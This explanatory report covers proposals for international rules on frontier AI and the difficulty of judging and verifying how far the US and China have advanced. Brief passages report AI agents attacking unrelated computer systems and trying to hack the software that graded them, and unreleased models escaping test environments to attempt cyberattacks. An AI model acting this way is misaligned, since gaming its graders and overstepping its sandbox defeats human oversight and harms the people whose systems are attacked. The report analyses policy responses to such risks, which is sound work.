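# Calls for global rules on frontier AI, and the problem of knowing how far the United States and China have advanced

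## Frontier AI, the two leading countries, and two meanings of "verify"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and interpreting images. Company leaders, researchers and some governments want international rules on these models, mainly because they fear the models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, or could escape human control. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and the bank JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), calls the competition "fundamentally a two-country race". Rules that left out either country would therefore miss many of the models they are meant to govern. But each government worries that the other is further ahead than it looks, or would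 keep advancing in secret after signing an agreement.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold for their size or the computation behind them. The boundary therefore moves as models improve, which keeps the definition current but makes it hard to use in a rule, because developers need to know in advance whether the rule applies. Proposals for regulation often use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability for this reason.

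### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems. A training run is a computation in either stage that produces a model or makes it more capable.

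Inference means running a trained model to do work or answer a question. It used to matter less for capability than training did. But newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more computation for those steps. Developers can therefore use chips to improve a model's results after training ends, and an observer who counts the chips in a building cannot tell how many are used for training.

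Compute refers to the chips and processing that training and inference require. Researchers measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. A hundred thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need a little under 12 days, though real runs take longer because chips spend some time waiting for data.

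The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates in *Verification of Frontier AI* that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is about a thousandfold increase every five years. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only the very largest projects in 2025, but at that rate it would cover many more a few years later.

Compute is an imperfect guide to capability because better algorithms and data can produce a stronger model from the same chips. Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains one model on the outputs of a more powerful one, giving the new model some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can help a follower catch up.

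### Open-weight, closed and unreleased models

Once training is finished, the weights are a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. How much outsiders can find out depends on what the developer does with the file.

An open-weight model is one whose weights (numbers also called parameters) anyone can download, run and test. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and allowed developers anywhere to run and adapt it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A foreign laboratory can test the model however it likes on its own machines, without Moonshot's help or permission.

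The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights and sells access over the internet. Outsiders can measure much of the model's ability by sending it questions and scoring the answers, but they cannot examine the weights, and they depend on the developer for continued access.

An unreleased model is one that its developer tests or uses internally but has not offered to the public. In 2025, for example, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. Outsiders learn of such models mostly when the developer decides to talk about them. Bengio and colleagues single out systems used only inside AI companies as something the public and policymakers know especially little about.

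American companies have mostly kept their best models closed, while many leading Chinese companies have published their weights. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) links the American choice to revenue from subscriptions and licences, and quotes the technology specialist Alvin Graylin's view that open release lets Chinese laboratories enlist developers around the world to improve and test their models. These are commercial choices, though, and companies can reverse them. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba withheld the weights of its November 2026 flagship, though it had published those of earlier flagships in the same family. An analyst who judged China only by its downloadable models would now miss one of its main contenders.

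### The developers and their chips

As of December 2026, the contest at the top in the United States is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI also builds large models, as do Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. The Chinese list is much longer. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, and the big technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. So do MiniMax, StepFun, SenseTime, iFlytek and Baichuan, as well as companies whose main business is something else, such as the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

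Gul argues that this dispersal makes Chinese progress hard for foreigners to gauge, because strong models keep coming from unexpected places. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The dispersal also matters for anyone designing an agreement. Inspectors in the United States could concentrate on a handful of companies, whereas in China they might have to track dozens, at least until the cost of frontier training forced some to drop out.

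Advanced chips matter because frontier training needs them in enormous numbers and very few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China because a government can stop chips at a border, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, and presume refusal for anything more powerful. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales to data centres abroad in November 2026 to make it harder for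 Chinese companies, among others, to train advanced models on American chips. These controls hinder Chinese developers but have not stopped them. According to Gul, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

### Assessing capability and verifying compliance

Writers on AI governance use the word "verify" for two different tasks. One is capability assessment, which means estimating how capable a rival's AI is, with or without the rival's help. The other is verification in the strict sense, which means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its terms.

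Specialists in arms-control-style agreements for AI generally use "verify" in the strict sense. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses as its guiding case a bilateral agreement under which the American and Chinese governments would check each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief applies the word more broadly, to almost any claim that a developer might make about a system, including its scores on capability tests. The board hopes that verification will supply trusted information about "AI capacities and trajectories". That is a task for capability assessment, and a method that works well for either assessing capabilities or checking compliance may do little for the other.

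Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare the number of chips in every large data centre, and inspectors visited one of them. They could count the chips and confirm that the total matched the declaration. They would know that the promise held at that site, but not how good the models trained there were. Moonshot, for instance, says it raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent in developing Kimi K3, and a count of its chips would not have shown such a gain.

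If an American laboratory downloaded Kimi K3 and tested it for a month, it would learn in detail how well the model writes software or solves scientific problems, but not what Moonshot is training next, how many chips the company is using for it, or whether the work breaks any commitment China has made.

The two tasks also differ in how much they depend on the country being examined. A government can assess a rival without an agreement, by testing released models, reading research papers and using its intelligence services. Verification requires a rule to check against, and its more demanding forms also require the other side's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that the large-scale computing a country declares complies with the rules and that the country is not doing more of it at undeclared sites.

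Governments are more likely to cooperate with checks that reveal little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a data centre's location or computing capacity could give away other strategic information. One technique the Board discusses, confidential computing, would let an evaluator run an agreed test on a secret model and learn only the result, although the Board doubts that current versions would withstand every attack by a state. On this view, good verification lets a rival learn whether the rule is being followed and as little else as possible. A government that wants to know how far the other side has advanced would want checks that reveal as much as possible.

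In practice the tasks overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort built on its existing intelligence capabilities. A satellite photograph of a new data centre could then be evidence both about China's total computing power and of a violation. Some rules would also require capability tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test how much new models would ease access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. Checking compliance with that rule involves measuring a capability, but only the one the rule names and only in the models it covers.

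Governing frontier AI internationally requires both kinds of knowledge, because lacking either causes a different harm. Beliefs about the rival's position drive the race, whether or not they are accurate. According to DW, the American view is that whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years. A government that thinks it may be losing therefore has a strong reason to speed up. Baker and colleagues saw the effect on domestic law in 2025, when lawmakers in both countries appeared to be retreating from their more ambitious proposals for regulating large-scale AI to avoid falling behind the other country.

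Doubt about compliance discourages countries from slowing down. A country that slows down while its rival secretly continues loses its position and may gain little safety, since an uncontrollable system built abroad could cause damage everywhere. Baker and colleagues conclude that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same. Few countries seem ready to establish that trust. Qiao and colleagues used public information to assess the preparedness of 24 countries, and found most relatively strong in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance.

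Solving one of the problems would not solve the other. Even if Washington and Beijing each knew exactly how advanced the other's best models were, neither could be sure that the other would later honour a limit. Perfect inspections would let each confirm that the other had stopped, but without that knowledge of the other's models, a government asked to sign would not know whether it was agreeing to stop level with its rival or behind it.

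## What the calls for international rules ask for, and the argument behind them

The proposals ask governments for different things. Some advocates want only the means to slow frontier AI down if necessary. Others want national laws under which companies would slow down now, and still others want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, or a worldwide halt that might last decades. Nearly all reason from the same few premises. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is and how long it would take to make it safe.

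The early appeals were general. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no rule. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. Soon afterwards the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories to this call, including five Nobel laureates.

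In 2026 people inside the leading companies began to make such appeals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company co-founders and chief scientists now champion a cause that once belonged to sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

### The means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and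 Jack Clark. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that the list soon grew to 1,224 names and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that it is hard to predict how much it would speed up progress. They argue that industry, government and society therefore "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later examined the statement's claims and gave its starting point qualified support, writing in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research "has empirical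 support".

The request is for the option to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for doing so "if it ever becomes necessary", so an employee who found the present pace acceptable could still sign. That probably helps explain the breadth of support, as does OpenAI's part in the drafting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the language, according to Axios. The request has some force even for people who see no emergency, because the tools take time to build and a government that started only when it needed them would not have them in time.

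### A slower pace, under national law

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities now. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One argument for international rules was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that, left unchecked, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

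The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack into the software that graded their performance. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is one executive's judgement, but it is based on a real incident, and Amodei reports similar, less severe ones at other companies, including Anthropic.

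Extra time would help little unless researchers could use it. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI would not have given researchers useful time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) can learn from. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

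The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
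3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Without the third step, China limits how far the democracies could slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of the essay, describes Amodei's position that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

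This position makes the plan depend on China more than the order of its steps suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is still roughly right, the democracies could not on their own gain the year or two that Amodei wants. They would have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down too.

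Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, says that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the rest of Amodei's position on China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Coordination and export controls conflict to some extent, because the controls that preserve the American lead also give China a grievance to raise in any negotiation.

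Most of the November essay concerns American law. Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, he also proposes a speed limit under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

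### An international body that could coordinate a slowdown

OpenAI's leaders have put more weight on an international institution. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in the company's plan, *Built for broad benefit*, that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep up. Their reason is that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

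The plan does not specify who would belong to the organisation, who would decide that a slowdown was needed, or how anyone would enforce the decision. OpenAI has given some of these details elsewhere. In May the company supported a governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman described a US-led forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

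The forum would have to assess AI capabilities for its analysis and verify that its standards were being met. The main incentive to join is access to advanced AI. That could attract countries with no frontier developers, but China already has strong models and could find the offer easier to refuse, particularly from a body led by the United States.

The first goal in OpenAI's plan is to build an automated AI researcher, and the company expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. This is the development that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to be able to slow. Altman and Pachocki reply that alignment is a hard research problem, and that their researchers will need AI to make enough progress on it. This will work only if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up everything else.

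### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, thinks this is an irresponsible gamble. In November 2025 four of its researchers published the draft treaty mentioned above, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop worldwide progress towards superintelligence.

The draft's main limit is on training. At its suggested thresholds, the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is probably less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Coalition officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could still run existing models.

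A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would have to run without interruption for two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore break the rule on approval fairly quickly, but would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

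Limits on compute alone would not hold for long, because algorithms keep improving. The draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^24 at the start, so work as dangerous as the most dangerous first permitted would no longer need approval. The MIRI researchers therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They admit that this is controversial and say they are "not excited" about it, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

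An executive council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would pressure violators and outsiders with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The halt would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve.

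The MIRI draft and Amodei's essays differ on how much extra time would help. Amodei expects a year or two of work on today's models to make a large difference. The MIRI researchers argue that the decisive test comes only once, because a method that works on models too weak to take over may fail on the first model strong enough to do so, and nobody could then correct the mistake. They conclude that a short pause would leave governments unable to tell whether the problem had been solved. They also acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist, and set out stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building.

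### The argument they share

A supporter of any of these proposals could accept most of the following argument:

1. Frontier AI can cause serious harm beyond the borders of the country that develops it.
2. Competition makes developers take more risk than they would otherwise choose.
3. If one country holds back alone, the other catches up or pulls ahead.
4. Both countries would be better off if both held back.
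5. So few parties matter at the frontier that an agreement among them is feasible.

An example from game theory shows how the middle three fit together. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain frontier development or to race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

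| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 4 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so does China. Both therefore race and get 4, although mutual restraint would give each of them 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compares the competition between laboratories. It can arise even if neither side is aggressive or badly informed. Promises alone do not help, because a country that believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own.

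The table leaves out any special danger that a country brings on itself by racing, such as losing control of a system it has built in haste. Suppose that this danger costs the racer 3 points:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by matching the other, since restraint is worth 6 rather than 5 if the other holds back, and racing is still worth 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each country is willing to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 6*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one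 half. Evidence about the other side's behaviour could be enough to change the decision, with no need for punishment.

If the danger is greater, so that racing takes 5 points off a country's score, each country should stop even if the other does not, because restraint scores higher either way (6 against 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 0 against −1 if it races). If the deduction is below 2 points, the prisoner's dilemma remains.

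Only the danger that a country creates for itself gives it a reason to stop racing alone. Suppose that the United States also loses 3 points when China races. It loses those points whether or not it races itself, so the loss gives it no reason to hold back. Harm that crosses the border does make mutual racing worse for both countries, and so makes an agreement more valuable.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how large the danger is. The MIRI researchers think superintelligence would threaten everyone, including its builder, so racing would be irrational for any government that agreed with them. Amodei also sees a serious danger, but he thinks falling behind China would be a grave loss too. What governments do will depend on how much danger they see, and the MIRI researchers concede in their draft that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough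 to agree to a halt.

### Harm across borders, and the case for resilience

The best evidence that frontier AI can do harm abroad concerns cyberattacks. Amodei has pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Computer networks cross borders, and an engineered disease would too. The evidence that AI could cause human extinction consists of arguments and expert opinion. The MIRI draft cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their answers show that the worry is common among specialists, but there is no record of past cases to check them against.

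Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this but doubt that governments should concentrate on the frontier. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so in their view automated AI research, which they take seriously, need not lead to superintelligence. They prefer to rely on resilience, the capacity of institutions to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider badly neglected.

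This is a powerful objection to expecting sudden economic upheaval. It is a weaker objection to expecting attacks, because an attacker does not have to wait for society to adopt a technology. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) describes unreleased models that escaped from test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks, all without any organisation having to reform itself first. The MIRI researchers add that defence may come too late even where it eventually wins, because AI systems may for a time be able to attack infrastructure that nobody has yet hardened. Adequate defence against some biological weapons may be infeasible.

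Slowing development and building resilience are compatible, however. Altman and Pachocki want a slowdown partly so that resilience can catch up, and resilience would help against existing models, which limits on new training cannot remove from circulation. The dispute is over which to prioritize, and that depends on how often a new capability will both arrive suddenly and be hard to defend against.

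### Commercial pressure, and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, doubts that companies need help to be careful. He told CBS News in September that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports the view that developers are responsible for their products' safety. Bolt (2026) makes the same argument more bluntly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, writing that companies that want to slow down can do so without asking the government. When Amodei published the November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by having the government impose costs that only established companies can bear.

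Sacks is right that any company could slow down tomorrow. The companies answer that this would achieve little, because a rival would take the lead and the customers. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. Nor could the companies simply agree to slow down together, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

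The same pressure exists in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to be as good at that work within six months to a year. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," Liu writes, reasoning that other companies' models would end Liu's career even if Liu slacked off.

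The charge of capture is harder to dismiss, because the companies do stand to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained commercial race invites the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone down could preserve its position. Some details of the November plan are evidence against a simple scheme of this kind. The plan asks Congress to let states go further and to keep companies liable for harm even after they have followed the rules, which a company looking for protection would be unlikely to request. Even if the plan is sincere, it could still favour its author in ways the author does not notice.

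Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is necessary, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for people outside the industry to write the rules and choose the evaluators. It does not show that competition is harmless, and Karpf, who makes the charge forcefully, thinks competition is harmful.

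### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The case for American speed assumes that China has the same goal. Some critics think that China's leaders care more about spreading useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices than about building superintelligence, and that Americans have projected their own ambition onto them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* offers a history that fits this view. It recounts that in 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China in particular. Washington then set out to help American companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and to slow China down. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

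Bauschard also objects to the word "lead", because one country could have the better model for mathematics while the other had more robots, more factories using AI and a larger electricity supply. Building drones requires minerals, components, engineers and supply chains, which a higher place on a leaderboard does not provide. To matter militarily, a lead would have to be a specific advantage, such as an ability to break into weapons systems in ways the other side could not detect or repair, and it would have to last beyond the next model release. In Bauschard's view, Amodei's September essay asserts that a Chinese lead would bring domination but does not show how.

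These are good reasons to distrust the more dramatic claims about falling behind, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that one-sided restraint lets the other country catch up. Chinese companies release strong general-purpose models whatever their government's ultimate aim, and they would keep improving them while American companies paused. The government's aim can also change, particularly if an American pause made first place look attainable.

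The objection most weakens the argument that the United States should go faster, and in one respect it also helps the case for an agreement. If China's leaders do not much want superintelligence, they would give up little by promising not to build it. In the first table, China's reward for racing alone would be below 8, and if it fell below 6, China would prefer mutual restraint without any threat or inducement.

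Bauschard adds that the race itself could make war more likely if the United States gained a large lead. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The research firm FP Analytics raised this possibility in March 2025. The argument is speculative, as is the fear of Chinese domination it responds to.

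### Whether China would cheat

Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each side only if both actually hold back. Many Americans expect that China would sign an agreement, continue in secret and gain an unassailable lead, leaving the United States with the worst outcome in the table. The more a government believes that AI will decide the balance of power, the more tempted it must be to cheat in this way, and the more it will suspect the other side of planning to do so.

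Most advocates of an agreement accept that the United States and China don't trust each other. The MIRI draft predicts that each government will assume the other is hiding chips, so it rejects voluntary declarations. Chinese officials also find American promises hard to trust. Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to keep those promises, argues that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", which does not sound to Chinese officials like an offer of equal restraint.

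The reply is that cheating benefits the cheat only if it goes unnoticed for long enough. In the first table, a cheat gets 8 while the other side still holds back, but both get 4 once the other side finds out and resumes racing. If both keep holding back, each gets a steady 6. If each month counts equally, a cheat therefore comes out ahead only by staying hidden for more than half of the time in question. The chips for a frontier training run are also hard to conceal.

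This reply fails if a short lead can become permanent, because a cheat who reached a decisive capability before being discovered would never face the period of 4s. Detection also doesn't stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that a country that keeps its chips could resume training quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. They accept this risk so that people can go on using existing AI. The objection therefore shows that an agreement without inspection would be reckless. Whether inspection could be good enough is a technical question, and the answer will differ from one rule to another. For example, a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to find than a change in how a company uses its own models for research.

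The table uses the same numbers for both countries, but the United States is ahead, and restraint would tend to keep it there. This is also an obstacle to an agreement, even if neither country would cheat. Salib expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so an agreement would need terms that made restraint worth as much to China as it is in the table.

### Few parties, and the danger of concentrated power

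Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than two hundred can, and the United States and China could together regulate nearly all frontier developers. But the MIRI draft estimates that if both countries stopped development and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years. The deal would therefore have to expand into a system of rules that also covers everyone else.

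That prospect alarms people who fear concentrated power more than they fear AI. MIRI's executive council would begin with two members, and MIRI wants to keep it small so that it can act quickly. The council would oversee every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, decide which research people could pursue, and punish countries that had no part in writing the rules. Altman's forum would be milder, but it too would reward countries that obey with access to technology they might come to depend on. A government with secret ambitions could use either body to disarm its competitors. Even without such ambitions, a government could find the power hard to give up.

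Supporters of international rules usually answer that an unregulated race also concentrates power. If AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, the winner could be one company or one state, with no treaty to restrain it. Altman and Pachocki say they do not want power concentrated "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to prevent such concentration, and wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

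Liu's remedy conflicts with the proposals for control because once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can limit who uses the model or withdraw it after discovering a danger. Wide access protects people against domination by whoever owns the best models, but exposes them to misuse by anyone who can download one. Because the choice depends partly on what the models can do, a rule could leave weaker models open and cover only the most dangerous training. A narrower rule would also give an international authority less power to abuse and fewer chips, laboratories and researchers to watch.

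## How far apart the two countries look on public tests

If, as Amodei holds, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, the size of that lead matters in practice. Published estimates put Chinese models released in 2026 between about six weeks and about eight months behind US models, and some writers give a percentage instead. The estimates differ partly because evaluators use different tests, and partly because they use "the gap" to mean different quantities.

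### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A capability gap is the difference between two countries' best models on some scale at a given time. A calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. Catch-up time is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

The gap can shrink while the lag stays the same. In this invented example, the leader's progress slows down and the follower repeats it exactly six months later:

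| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 120 | 100 | 20 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 130 | 120 | 10 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 135 | 130 | 5 points | 6 months |

Someone who looked only at the scores would think the follower had almost caught up, though it is as many months behind as ever. But when progress speeds up, the gap widens even if the lag stays the same. If Amodei is right that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, a three-month lag at the end of the year is a larger difference in ability than it was in 2025.

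An analyst can calculate a lag from past results, but estimating catch-up time requires a forecast. The follower might close the gap faster than the leader opened it, because it can copy published methods and learn from the leader's models. It might also take longer, if the next level needs chips it cannot buy. In July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 made such a forecast in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by extending the trend of the best Chinese models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The trend reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, nearly eight months after the forecast, although the best Chinese model in July lagged by only about five months based on past results.

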